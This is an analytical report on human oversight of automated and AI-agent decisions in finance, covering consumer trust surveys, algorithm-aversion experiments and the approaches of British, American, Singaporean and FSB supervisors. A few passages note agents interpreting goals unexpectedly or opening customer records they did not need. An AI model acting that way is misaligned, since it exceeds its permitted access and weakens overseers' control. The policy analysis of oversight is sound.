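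| Measured against the human alternative | No human could act in time | Yes | Against expert graders | Only against physicians reading its notes | No |
| Limited, reversible loss | Mostly | Limited for the lender, less so for the borrower | Partly, through yearly tests | Partly, through drug list and short renewals | No |
| Errors show quickly | Yes | No | Not missed disease | Some | No |
| Narrow, stable task | Narrow but not stable | Narrow but sensitive to the economy | Yes | Fairly | Narrow |
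| Named party pays | Bank, for fraud | Often the lender | Maker | Company | Recipients paid first |
| Route to a person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at any point | Poor |
| Release in stages | Usually | Gradual | Trial before release | Yes, still in phase one | Pilots that did not stop it |

No accepted case meets every condition. It helps when errors surface quickly, but this isn't essential. If errors stay hidden, the operator has to look for them, as mortgage lenders do by rechecking closed loans and clinics do by repeating the eye test every year. A narrow task is easier to test, but Robodebt shows that software can perform a narrow task consistently and still be wrong each time.

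Staged release is useful only if a bad result stops the next stage. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, an executive at the technology company Cognizant describes giving agents more autonomy as trust in them increases. Trust can grow because nobody has found the errors, so it should be based on measurement. An opinion article on Mondaq recommends starting with simple agents whose mistakes can be recovered from, and moving to complex, consequential work only later. That order is sensible, but success with office email is weak evidence that an agent can safely make payments.

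Allowing decisions without individual review seems justified only if three conditions are met. Somebody other than the affected person must bear the cost of mistakes, because an operator that can pass on that cost has little reason to look for mistakes. The affected person must be able to reach someone who can change the outcome. And the operator needs evidence that the software does at least as well as the realistic alternative, which may be a hurried doctor or no doctor.

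Robodebt shows that the rule itself must also be lawful and valid, a requirement missing from the list. Accuracy tests can't establish this. If the department had tested its software against employees who also used averaging, their results would have matched perfectly, whether or not averaging was lawful.

It also matters what happens to someone who does nothing. A Doctronic patient who ignores the software's questions gets no prescription renewal from it but can still see a doctor. A welfare recipient who ignored a Robodebt letter could end up with a debt. When not responding leads to harm, the people least able to respond suffer most, and including a telephone number in the letter doesn't protect them.

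### When the system is better on average

It is hard to decide whether to accept decisions without individual review when a system makes fewer mistakes than people but its mistakes are irreversible or fall on one group. Suppose employees decide 3% of 100,000 cases wrongly and software only 1%. Requiring employees to decide would cause 2,000 extra errors. If those errors are missed diseases, the requirement leads to deaths. People harmed by a slow or inaccurate human process have as strong a claim to protection as people harmed by software, even though they rarely learn that software would have spared them. Adding a reviewer to the software may not help either, since a reviewer who overrides too many correct decisions can increase the total number of errors.

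The average can hide who bears the errors, however. Suppose 5,000 of those people belong to a group for which the software is wrong 8% of the time, while employees are wrong 3% of the time for everybody:

| Who decides | Errors in the small group | Errors among the other 95,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 150 | 2,850 | 3,000 |
| Software | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Employees for the small group, software for the rest | 150 | 600 | 750 |

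Someone who didn't know which group they belonged to would prefer the software to the employees, but someone who knew she was in the small group would not, and the benefit to other people doesn't answer her objection. The third arrangement produces fewer errors than either, so the choice between software and employees in the average-accuracy argument is often a false one. But the third arrangement requires the operator to identify the group in advance, may mean slower service for its members, and could be unlawful if the group is defined by race or sex. The operator might instead route cases by what causes the errors, such as irregular income.

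Using American mortgage data, Andreas Fuster and colleagues found in 2022 that machine learning predicted default more accurately overall, but that Black and Hispanic borrowers would be less likely than others to gain if lenders switched to it.

Software can also make the same mistake about a person at every institution that uses it. Suppose three loan officers each wrongly refuse 3% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all three refuse only about one good applicant in 37,000. If three lenders instead use the same software with a 1% error rate, all three refuse one in 100. The real difference is smaller because loan officers share some prejudices and see the same payslips, but a lower error rate at each lender can still leave more people without a loan.

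An institution therefore owes the individual more than a low error rate. She should be able to learn the reason for a decision, correct the facts and have someone reconsider the outcome. None of this requires a person to review every decision in advance. A quick correction afterwards is enough for a wrongly refused card payment, but an irreversible decision against someone, such as an eviction, requires a hearing first because a successful appeal can't undo the harm.

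Waiting for review can cause irreversible harm, as when a heart patient runs out of tablets. A provisional decision may then be best. Software could renew the prescription for a week while a physician reads the case, which limits the risks of both a wrong renewal and a gap in treatment.

Some decisions have no safe default while they await human review. A cancer grows untreated whether software wrongly clears the scan or the scan waits for a second reader the clinic doesn't have. If nobody can tell which patients the software does worse for, it seems right to choose the procedure that misses fewer cancers, but only on evidence as good as the MASAI trial's. The operator would still have to keep looking for a group the software does worse for, and compensate patients harmed by its errors.

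## Whether customers trust automated financial decisions

Operators and authorities decide whether software may act without individual review, but customers can often decide whether to use it. Customers' *trust* in a system is their willingness to rely on it, and their *reliance* is whether they do. *Trustworthiness* is whether the system deserves their trust.

Customers' reliance on automated financial decisions can differ widely from their trust in them. Anyone who pays by card relies on fraud-screening software, but most cardholders have probably never thought about it, so their reliance isn't evidence of trust. People also turn down advice that would help them. In a 2012 study by Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues, a German brokerage offered free, unbiased investment advice to about 8,000 customers. Only about 5% accepted, and those who most needed the advice were the least likely to take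 it. Those who accepted it mostly didn't follow it.

### What British consumers say

The most detailed recent evidence comes from the FCA's *AI Consumer Research* (2026), a survey for the Mills Review of AI in retail finance, described earlier. The firm Yonder conducted the survey online in April 2026 with 5,026 UK adults who had a bank account. Yonder set quotas for age, ethnicity, internet ability and other characteristics to make the sample representative, though people who join online panels may still be unusually comfortable with technology.

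Of the 92% of adults who did at least one personal-finance task, such as budgeting, 16% used AI to help. They mostly used it as an aid, with 72% asking it to summarise or explain information and 61% asking it to suggest what they should do. Only 14% of these AI users, or about 2% of all adults, had given it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software.

Yonder also described five possible AI services, each in three versions. The AI only makes recommendations in the first version, asks permission before each action in the second, and acts alone within the customer's goals or instructions in the third. Each respondent saw all three versions of one service. The table shows how many said they would definitely or probably use each version.

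| Service | AI recommends | AI acts with permission each time | AI acts alone within set goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| Moving money between the customer's accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| All services | 36% | 30% | 20% |

Moving money between a customer's own accounts is probably the easiest of these actions to reverse, yet it was the least popular. People may see little benefit in it, or they may dislike software handling their money. Either way, customers don't seem to rank these services by how much harm a mistake could do.

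In a press release, the FCA describes the 20% as equivalent to 11 million adults who are likely to use AI that acts autonomously. But only 4%, equivalent to roughly 2 million people, said they definitely would, while 68% said they definitely or probably would not. The decline from 36% to 20% may be exaggerated, because everyone saw the versions in order of increasing autonomy and could tell what the researchers were comparing.

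Yonder also asked people to rate their concern about 12 possible harms on a seven-point scale. Some 68% of respondents gave a rating of 5 or more to misuse of their personal or financial data, and 67% did so for being left unprotected if something goes wrong. The average respondent rated more than eight of the 12 harms this highly, so some of the concern may be a general unease that people express about any harm a survey lists.

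The answers about what would change people's minds are more useful, because respondents could choose at most three things. Clear rules to protect them if something went wrong came first, with 32%, followed by a proven record of accuracy and reliability, with 30%. Being able to opt out or speak to a human at any point got 22%, and 24% said nothing on the list would help.

### What stated willingness cannot show

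Only 13% of the survey's respondents would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, yet 20% would use one that acts alone on their finances. These answers are hard to reconcile, because even the version that only makes recommendations about moving money has to monitor the customer's bank accounts. People seem to judge a service more favorably when they read about its benefits than when they are asked for the access it needs. The survey's descriptions also left out the price, the provider and who would pay for a mistake.

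Figures for current use also depend heavily on the question asked. Digital Watch's *Millions turn to AI to manage finances across the UK* reports that, according to Lloyds Banking Group, over 28 million adults, about half the adult population, had used AI for money matters in the past year. That figure may include people who only once asked a chatbot to explain a savings account.

Surveys in other countries also find that use and trust differ. In 2025, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with KPMG, published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. The survey covered AI in general, so its figures are not directly comparable with the British ones about money.

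### When people prefer the algorithm

Experiments can measure reliance more directly by paying people according to how well they choose. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2014), participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Most chose the model if they knew nothing about its performance. Those who had watched it make mistakes were much less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. They were less forgiving of the model's small errors than of the human's larger ones.

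Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the opposite effect in six experiments. People gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included making estimates from a picture and predicting which songs would be popular. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people, which made their forecasts less accurate.

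The two findings are compatible, because people may welcome an algorithm's advice until they see it fail or have to let it replace their own judgement. A bank's customers are likely to notice when its software wrongly refuses a card payment, but they don't see the frauds it prevents. They may therefore underestimate a system that performs well overall.

People also differ widely in whether they prefer a human or an algorithm. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people split about evenly when given a simple choice between the two in various settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many did not. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research in which people preferred human fund managers for investment decisions with a moral aspect. A bank might therefore find that the customers who like automated savings object to software deciding whether to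 repossess a home.

### A little control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would use an imperfect model more if they could change its output. In the first experiment, 288 participants predicted high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. They had nine facts about each student and could use a model that they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. The share who chose to use the model was 32% when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged and 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

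A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Largest permitted adjustment | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10, even though a 2-percentile change can barely reduce an average error of 17.5. Participants who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate, because more of them used the model.

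This helped the participants because the model was better than they were. A small amount of control could presumably also persuade people to use a model worse than they were. The British survey fits the idea that people value control, since willingness fell more when customers lost the right to approve each action (from 30% to 20%) than when the AI gained the ability to act (from 36% to 30%). But customers who approve every action may soon stop reading what they approve, as users of coding agents often do.

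### Pension savers with an AI adviser

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use financial advice from a general-purpose AI. The South Korean experiment recruited 400 employees aged 35 to 55 who bear the investment risk of their workplace pensions. Each divided a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products, saw one of two portfolios recommended by an AI, and could then revise the original choice. A performance bonus gave them a reason to take the task seriously.

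The researchers gave the same product information to two OpenAI models. GPT-4 Turbo produced an aggressive portfolio concentrated in a few products, and GPT-4o produced a more cautious and diversified one. Each participant saw one of the two portfolios, chosen at random, and knew only that it came from an AI.

After seeing the advice, 81% changed their portfolios. Of these, 95% moved towards the recommendation, on average by about half the suggested amount. Choi and colleagues found that the gap between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the gap between the cautious and aggressive recommendations. Adding a short written rationale made no detectable difference.

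The participants partly followed the AI's advice. Which model advised them affected how much risk they took, but had no detectable effect on their expected return for that risk. Participants who wrongly believed that their own first portfolio was better than the recommended one moved less towards the advice. How much people relied on the AI was therefore a poor guide to whether its advice was worth following.

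The experiment was run in spring 2024 with two models that are now old. It also had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show whether people preferred the AI to a human. Among British consumers who used AI when shopping for financial products, the share who said they followed its suggestion ranged from 14% for vehicle insurance to 25% for credit cards. Most compared its advice with other information, which may be a reasonable way to use it, and some of them may still have done what it suggested.

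### What people do with real money

Automated investment services, often called robo-advisers, have existed for over a decade. Alberto Rossi and Stephen Utkus found in 2024 that one such service, run by the American fund manager Vanguard, improved customers' diversification and risk-adjusted returns, especially for those whose investments had been poorly diversified. The service combines software with human advisers, so its popularity doesn't show that customers would trust the software alone. Many customers also already had Vanguard accounts and may have trusted the company more than the method.

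Services without human advisers have had mixed success. In 2024 JPMorgan closed its automated investment service in the United States, and Goldman Sachs transferred its own to Betterment, a specialist. These exits are only weak evidence of distrust, because small accounts earn little in fees and new customers are expensive to attract. According to Mills, only 9% of British consumers use traditional, human financial advice. Low use of automated advice could therefore mean that people don't want advice, or don't want to pay for it.

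AI agents that trade or spend are newer. The American investment platforms Robinhood and Public let customers connect their own agents to trade for them, and Robinhood also lets agents spend by credit card. Mills reports that in China, Alipay's system for agent payments handled 120 million transactions for 100 million users in one week in February 2026. Users averaged only 1.2 payments each, which looks more like trying out a feature than handing over their spending. The figures also don't show how many users came back or how closely they checked what the agent was buying.

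Even repeated use may not show trust if the customer never chose the service. Many people keep their employer's default pension arrangement out of inertia. If a bank turned on a savings agent for all its customers and few turned it off, that would be weak evidence that they trusted it. Better evidence would come from customers who chose the agent, knew what it could do, and kept it after it had made a mistake.

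### A barrier or a sound judgement

On one reading, distrust is a barrier that firms and regulators should lower, because it costs people money. Mills cites an estimate that £300 billion sits in low-interest British accounts. Someone who keeps £10,000 at 1% when a similar account pays 4% loses £300 a year, and an agent could prevent that. The forecasting experiments partly support this reading. Participants who avoided the better model earned smaller bonuses, and weak consumer protection can't explain their choice, since they had no savings at risk.

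On the other reading, distrust is a reasonable response to the difficulty of getting mistakes put right. A participant in one of the FCA's focus groups asked, "am I protected or is it, kind of, you signed this secret waiver?" People who follow investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot have no formal route to redress if it goes wrong.

Using an AI shopping agent could weaken protection that customers already have. Under Section 75 of Britain's Consumer Credit Act, a credit-card company shares the seller's liability for many purchases above £100. The consumer group Which? warned the FCA that if an agent stands between the customer and the seller, the card company may argue that this protection no longer applies.

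Weak redress can make it reasonable to refuse a service that would pay off on average. Suppose an agent saves a family £100 a year but has a 1% chance each year of losing them £5,000. The family gains £50 a year on average, but if they have only £6,000 in savings, they could sensibly decide the risk is too great. If the bank guaranteed a refund, the same agent would be worth using. In practice the family wouldn't know the 1% figure, which is another reason for caution.

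The British survey also suggests that some of the most trusting customers are mistaken about their protection. Yonder asked what people could do if investment advice from a tool such as ChatGPT went wrong. Of all respondents, 40% correctly answered that none of the formal routes offered would apply, while 21% chose at least one route that doesn't exist. The share choosing a wrong route was 41% among people who already used AI for their finances. These users were also less worried than average, so using AI seems to have reduced their concern without teaching them what protection they had.

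Redress therefore seems a better place to start than a campaign to increase trust, which could leave more people exposed. A refund guarantee would give cautious customers a reason to use a service and protect those who trust it too easily. It wouldn't persuade everyone, because some people have reasons other than distrust. When asked about barriers, 42% of respondents chose being able to manage their finances without help. A bank could measure the effect of redress by offering the same agent to two random groups of customers, with a refund guarantee for only one group, and comparing how many in each group use it.

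### Whether a human reviewer earns the trust

A bank might instead try to reassure customers by telling them that an employee reviews every decision. But customers cannot see what the employee catches, and the claim would be true even if the employee introduced more errors than they corrected.

The forecasting experiments give some reason to think such a claim would reassure customers. Participants cared a lot about having some control over the model but hardly at all about how much. If customers respond to human reviewers in the same way, a reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading would reassure them about as much as one who finds most of the errors. The comparison is imperfect because the participants made the adjustments themselves, whereas a customer has no control over the bank's employee.

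When people in the survey named their main barriers to using AI, 42% said they preferred to speak to a human about financial matters. An employee who approves their case without ever contacting them doesn't quite meet that preference. A telephone line to someone who can change the decision would do more for them, even if that person saw only the cases that customers raised.

Unearned reassurance can still help customers if it persuades them to use software that is better than the alternative. But it would be just as persuasive for bad software, and a bank that gains trust by mentioning a reviewer has less reason to find out how many errors the reviewer catches. A bank could test whether the quality of review affects trust by describing a fictional service to two groups of customers, telling one that its reviewers catch 20% of errors and the other that they catch 80%. If both groups were equally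 willing to use the service, they would be trusting it because it has reviewers, regardless of how many errors those reviewers catch.

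## What financial supervisors expect

Financial supervisors, the public authorities that examine financial firms, want evidence that a bank's controls work, even if customers may be reassured to hear that an employee reviews every decision. Finance is a hard case for automation because firms must validate their models, name the managers responsible for them, and document each control. These duties predate AI agents, and all three depend on someone being able to understand the system.

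To *validate* a model, staff who did not build it check whether its design makes sense, compare its predictions with what happened, and monitor it in use. If a model predicts whether borrowers will repay, a validator can see how much one missed payment changes the score and judge whether that is plausible. An agent that handles the whole application is harder to check because it may take different steps for two nearly identical applicants.

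In Britain, the duty to name managers comes from the senior managers regime. A bank must assign each of its main areas of business to a manager whom the regulators have approved. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulators can fine the manager only if they show that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. She needs to understand the system well enough to set limits and recognise when something is wrong, but she doesn't need to know about each loan.

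Banks could more easily meet their duty to document controls when employees made the decisions, because a loan file showed who had decided and which documents they had used. A bank that uses an AI agent must design records that show what the agent read and did.

### What firms told the Bank of England

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables on what was holding back AI in the firms it regulates. One was for British-focused banks, one for the largest international banks and one for insurers. The Bank's February 2026 summary reports the firms' views anonymously and does not set out the Bank's own policy.

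Several participants said traditional validation would not be sustainable in its current form as generative and agentic AI spread. They thought tracing how a model turns inputs into outputs no longer worked well for the most complex models. According to the summary, agentic AI also challenged the concept of a human in the loop. Several participants wanted firms to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do.

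This would make validation more practical, but outcome tests reveal only the failures that occur in the test cases. A validator who tested a mortgage model in 2005 on recent loans could have found it accurate, because house prices had been rising. A validator who understood how much the model depended on house prices could have asked what would happen if they fell. Testing for rare mistakes also takes many cases. By the earlier calculation for random samples, a bank would need about 300,000 error-free test runs to claim with 95% confidence that an agent makes fewer than one serious mistake in 100,000. Software can run that many tests, but the bank also needs a reliable way to judge the results.

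Similar concerns came up in the AI Consortium, a group of financial firms, technology companies and academics convened by the Bank and the FCA. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members thought keeping a human in the loop might become "increasingly strained" as agents move from back offices to market-facing work. One member expected some errors to become so hard to detect that firms would need to monitor a system's components in real time, not only its outputs. Some members also worried that using a kill switch on a faulty system could block payments across the financial system.

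At the June meeting recorded in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members observed that firms rely widely on a human in the loop, even though this may not be practical everywhere. They suggested more wargaming, in which firms simulate a failure to see how the system and its overseers respond. These are members' views and do not indicate future policy.

Firms that want to use agents have an interest in lighter validation, so their complaints about it aren't neutral evidence. But most roundtable participants saw no need yet for detailed AI rules, and several praised the existing model-risk principles of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Firms can support these principles and still complain about validation, because the principles describe what validation should achieve and leave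 firms some choice of method. Some participants did want the Bank to share examples of good and bad practice.

### Why risk departments are cautious

Banks usually divide responsibility for risk into three lines: the business that uses the software, the risk and compliance staff who check the business, and internal audit. Participants said the second line remained cautious about AI, which may delay deployment. They said this caution might come from a shortage of AI expertise and a wish to demonstrate full compliance with supervisors' expectations.

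Participants disagreed about whether this much caution was optimal or inevitable. Whether it is optimal depends on what the extra checking is likely to find. Suppose an agent would save a bank £100,000 a month, and the risk department spends six more months examining it, which costs £600,000 in lost savings. If the examination has a 10% chance of preventing a £10 million loss, it is worth £1 million on average and the bank should wait. If the chance is only 5%, it is worth £500,000 and the bank has waited too long. Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, and a risk officer is more likely to be blamed for approving a system that fails than for delaying a good one.

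The way firms classify models can add to the delay. At the June meeting, Consortium members noted that firms often classify generative AI systems as high-risk under frameworks such as the PRA's principles, which may prevent them from matching controls to the actual risk. A bank might then examine a tool that drafts internal notes almost as closely as one that approves loans.

### Positions in the United States and Singapore

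On 17 April 2026 the American bank regulators replaced the model-risk guidance they had used since 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, explains that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. In the card-payment system described earlier, it would therefore cover the statistical fraud model, but not the investigators' blocking rules or an AI agent that took over their calls to cardholders.

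The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. But a bank can't escape supervision by replacing a model with an agent. KPMG (2026) explains that supervisors will still criticise poor risk management when it is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. According to a footnote quoted in *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the vendor Roval AI, each bank's own governance should determine the controls for tools that the guidance doesn't cover.

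In April the regulators also said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Banks and the public can comment on such a request, but it imposes no duties, so a bank would not learn from it alone how to validate an agent.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, which cover all forms of AI, on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, and firms can phase them in. From October 2027, firms need governance, an inventory of their AI and a way to assess its risks. By October 2028, they must also meet the expectations on testing, monitoring and human control, and have the staff and technology to do so.

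According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, an inventory of AI systems should record each system's approved uses, its training data and the people accountable for it. A risk assessment should consider how much autonomy the system has and what could happen if it performs badly. Software that makes credit or insurance-underwriting decisions needs stricter controls, while a basic policy is enough for proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings. A bank remains accountable for AI it buys from another company. If it can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the product.

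MAS will consult in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful. Firms can already use material such as the voluntary runtime checkpoint described earlier. Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* describes another resource, an industry-written handbook whose accompanying toolkit covers agentic AI.

### The international bodies

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which cannot bind firms, published a draft of 12 practices on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. The June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), described the practices as a menu and not as an international standard.

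Under the draft's tenth practice, on human oversight, overseers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and firms should assess whether the overseers are effective. The options range from human approval of every decision to spot-checks, kill switches and customer appeals. For agents that execute transactions, possible controls include requiring human approval above a set value and denying the agent direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment.

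The FSB also suggested that firms check for rubber-stamping by investigating cases where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. This is a useful start, but it has the same limits as the approval rates discussed earlier.

Under the draft, firms have to assess an agent's actions as well as its results, because it could reach the right result by unacceptable means, such as opening customer records it didn't need. The FSB generally prefers firms to set thresholds for acceptable performance before they see the results. In one of its case studies, a large bank tested a machine-learning model for its trading business and found that it didn't consistently beat the existing model. The training data were also unrepresentative, so the bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

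The final text is stricter about agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses, and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB dropped a suggestion to treat agents as "synthetic employees", which JPMorgan Chase had criticised, and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports the FSB's view that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. Firms therefore have good reason to renew approval after such changes.

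According to the FSB's draft, some other international standard-setters have issued guidance specific to AI. The draft cites 2025 and 2026 publications by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the authorities that supervise securities markets.

### The British position and the Mills Review

The House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in April 2026 in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She defended rules that apply to every technology and said the Bank was continuing to review whether it needed further guardrails. The Bank also intended to build on its model-risk principles during 2026.

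Breeden reported that, on the available evidence, firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in ways that threatened the financial system as a whole. But the Bank's Financial Policy Committee expected the risk to rise, possibly quickly, and asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July, made seven recommendations to the FCA's board. A law-firm summary on Mondaq sets them out:

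- Review, within three to six months, how general-purpose language models outside financial regulation affect consumers' decisions, and seek stronger powers over critical technology suppliers.
- Coordinate more closely with other authorities, including on incidents that affect the whole system.
- Track how much autonomy firms give AI, and clarify how existing duties apply.
- Expand the FCA's AI Lab so that it can assess models independently of their makers.
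- Lead work on a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability.
- Use AI in the FCA's own supervision, so that it can monitor firms continuously.
- Convene the development of a free AI service for financial information and guidance.

The third recommendation matters most for human oversight. The review found that the senior managers regime works well at the operator, collaborator and consultant levels described earlier, and no respondent wanted to change its basic model of accountability. When a person approves only key steps or only monitors the system, it may be harder to identify the responsible manager or show that she took reasonable steps. The review suggested that the FCA clarify what those steps are. It also called for firms to demonstrate good outcomes through continuous monitoring instead of validating the system once.

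None of this changes a firm's duties until the FCA acts on it. When the summary appeared, the board still had to decide which recommendations, if any, to adopt.

### Four answers compared

| | Must a person approve every decision? | Who answers for errors? | What evidence do supervisors want? | Do they recognise AI that monitors AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model-risk guidance | No | The bank | Sound design, comparison with outcomes, and monitoring, for the models covered | Generative and agentic AI are out of scope |
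| Singapore's Guidelines | No, oversight depends on risk | The firm, with accountable people listed in its inventory | Inventory and risk assessments, then testing and monitoring | Consultation on agents comes in 2027 |
| FSB's sound practices | No, but agents need triggers for approval | Firms and individuals | Tests against set thresholds, records of agents' steps, and checks on overseers | Yes, in the June draft |
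| UK rules and the Mills Review | No general rule for AI | The firm, and a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps | Validation, plus continuous monitoring if the FCA follows Mills | Mills wants the FCA itself to supervise with AI |

Financial supervisors differ least on responsibility. A bank cannot blame its software or the software's supplier, and in Britain a manager may be held personally responsible. Supervisors differ more on what evidence would be enough, which a risk department needs to know before it can approve an agent.

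### Whether regulators have conceded that oversight cannot scale

The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* presented the June draft as a sign that human oversight was reaching its limits. Parts of the draft support this. The FSB wrote that monitoring of agents may sometimes need to be continuous or "performed by AI". It also expected that firms with many AI uses might need to have AI raise alerts and people respond to them. It suggested human approval of every decision only as an option that might suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health-insurance claims.

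But the same passage on AI monitoring adds that firms and individuals keep ultimate accountability. The draft also includes human approval for large transactions, and the final version emphasizes human oversight of risky uses more. Firms and Consortium members make the bluntest statements about the limits of human review. JPMorgan Chase, for example, told the FSB that human review may have practical limits with agents, but still called it an important safeguard for irreversible or high-impact actions.

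Supervisors never required a person to approve every automated decision, so it is also misleading to call this a concession. The algorithmic trading rules described earlier rely on limits and stop functions because nobody could read each order. American regulators left agents out of the guidance, so they haven't conceded anything about them either.

The FSB accepts that people can't watch every action of every agent, but still expects them to approve risky ones. This can work at high volume if few enough actions require approval. Suppose a bank's agents make a million payments a day and 0.5% of them exceed the value that requires approval. At three minutes each, the 5,000 approvals take about 42 reviewers. If volume grows tenfold, the bank needs about 417 reviewers or a higher threshold. A threshold therefore makes human approval practical for a time, but someone has to keep checking that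 the bank raises it in response to lower risk rather than a longer queue.

### Which barriers block autonomous decisions today

None of these supervisory documents prohibits banks from fully automating decisions. Other laws, such as the EU's data-protection rules, restrict some automated decisions about individuals, but banks already refuse card payments automatically. In the 2026 British survey described earlier, 46% of the firms that answered the detailed questions had agents that take actions within predefined rules.

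The staff time needed for validation is a bigger barrier, especially for agents that make consequential decisions. Suppose a bank has 60 AI systems, each takes 30 working days to validate, and an employee works 220 days a year. Validating every system once a year takes about eight employees. If suppliers change each system so much that it needs a full validation four times a year, the bank needs about 33. Replacing three of those four validations with two-day automated retests would reduce that to about ten. Consortium members complained that suppliers often update their models at short notice, so the difference could be large in practice. The bank must still be able to tell which changes are safe to check with a short retest.

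Uncertainty mostly causes delay. An opinion article in American Banker argues that the American exclusion leaves bankers to settle many questions about agents themselves. It cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, presumably from a small base. A British manager who doesn't know which steps a regulator would later consider reasonable may also prefer to keep a person in the loop, even one who catches few errors. Firms can reduce this uncertainty by starting with small, reversible decisions, but detailed rules written now could tie them to methods that soon become outdated.

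Differences between countries mainly affect firms that want to use one system in several places. Suppose a bank uses the same lending agent in New York, London and Singapore. The American model-risk guidance doesn't cover the agent, a senior manager is responsible for it in London, and Singapore will expect the bank to include it in an inventory from October 2027. Hong Kong has also introduced its own framework for banks, called ART, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). Roundtable participants said that such differences raise costs and prevent them from expanding AI across borders.

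Few British firms let agents initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, and supervision may not be the main reason. Some firms may have tested an agent and found it unreliable, or decided that the savings were too small. Clearer guidance would change little for such firms until the agents improved. It would be much more useful to a firm that has good test results but can't tell whether its supervisor would accept them.
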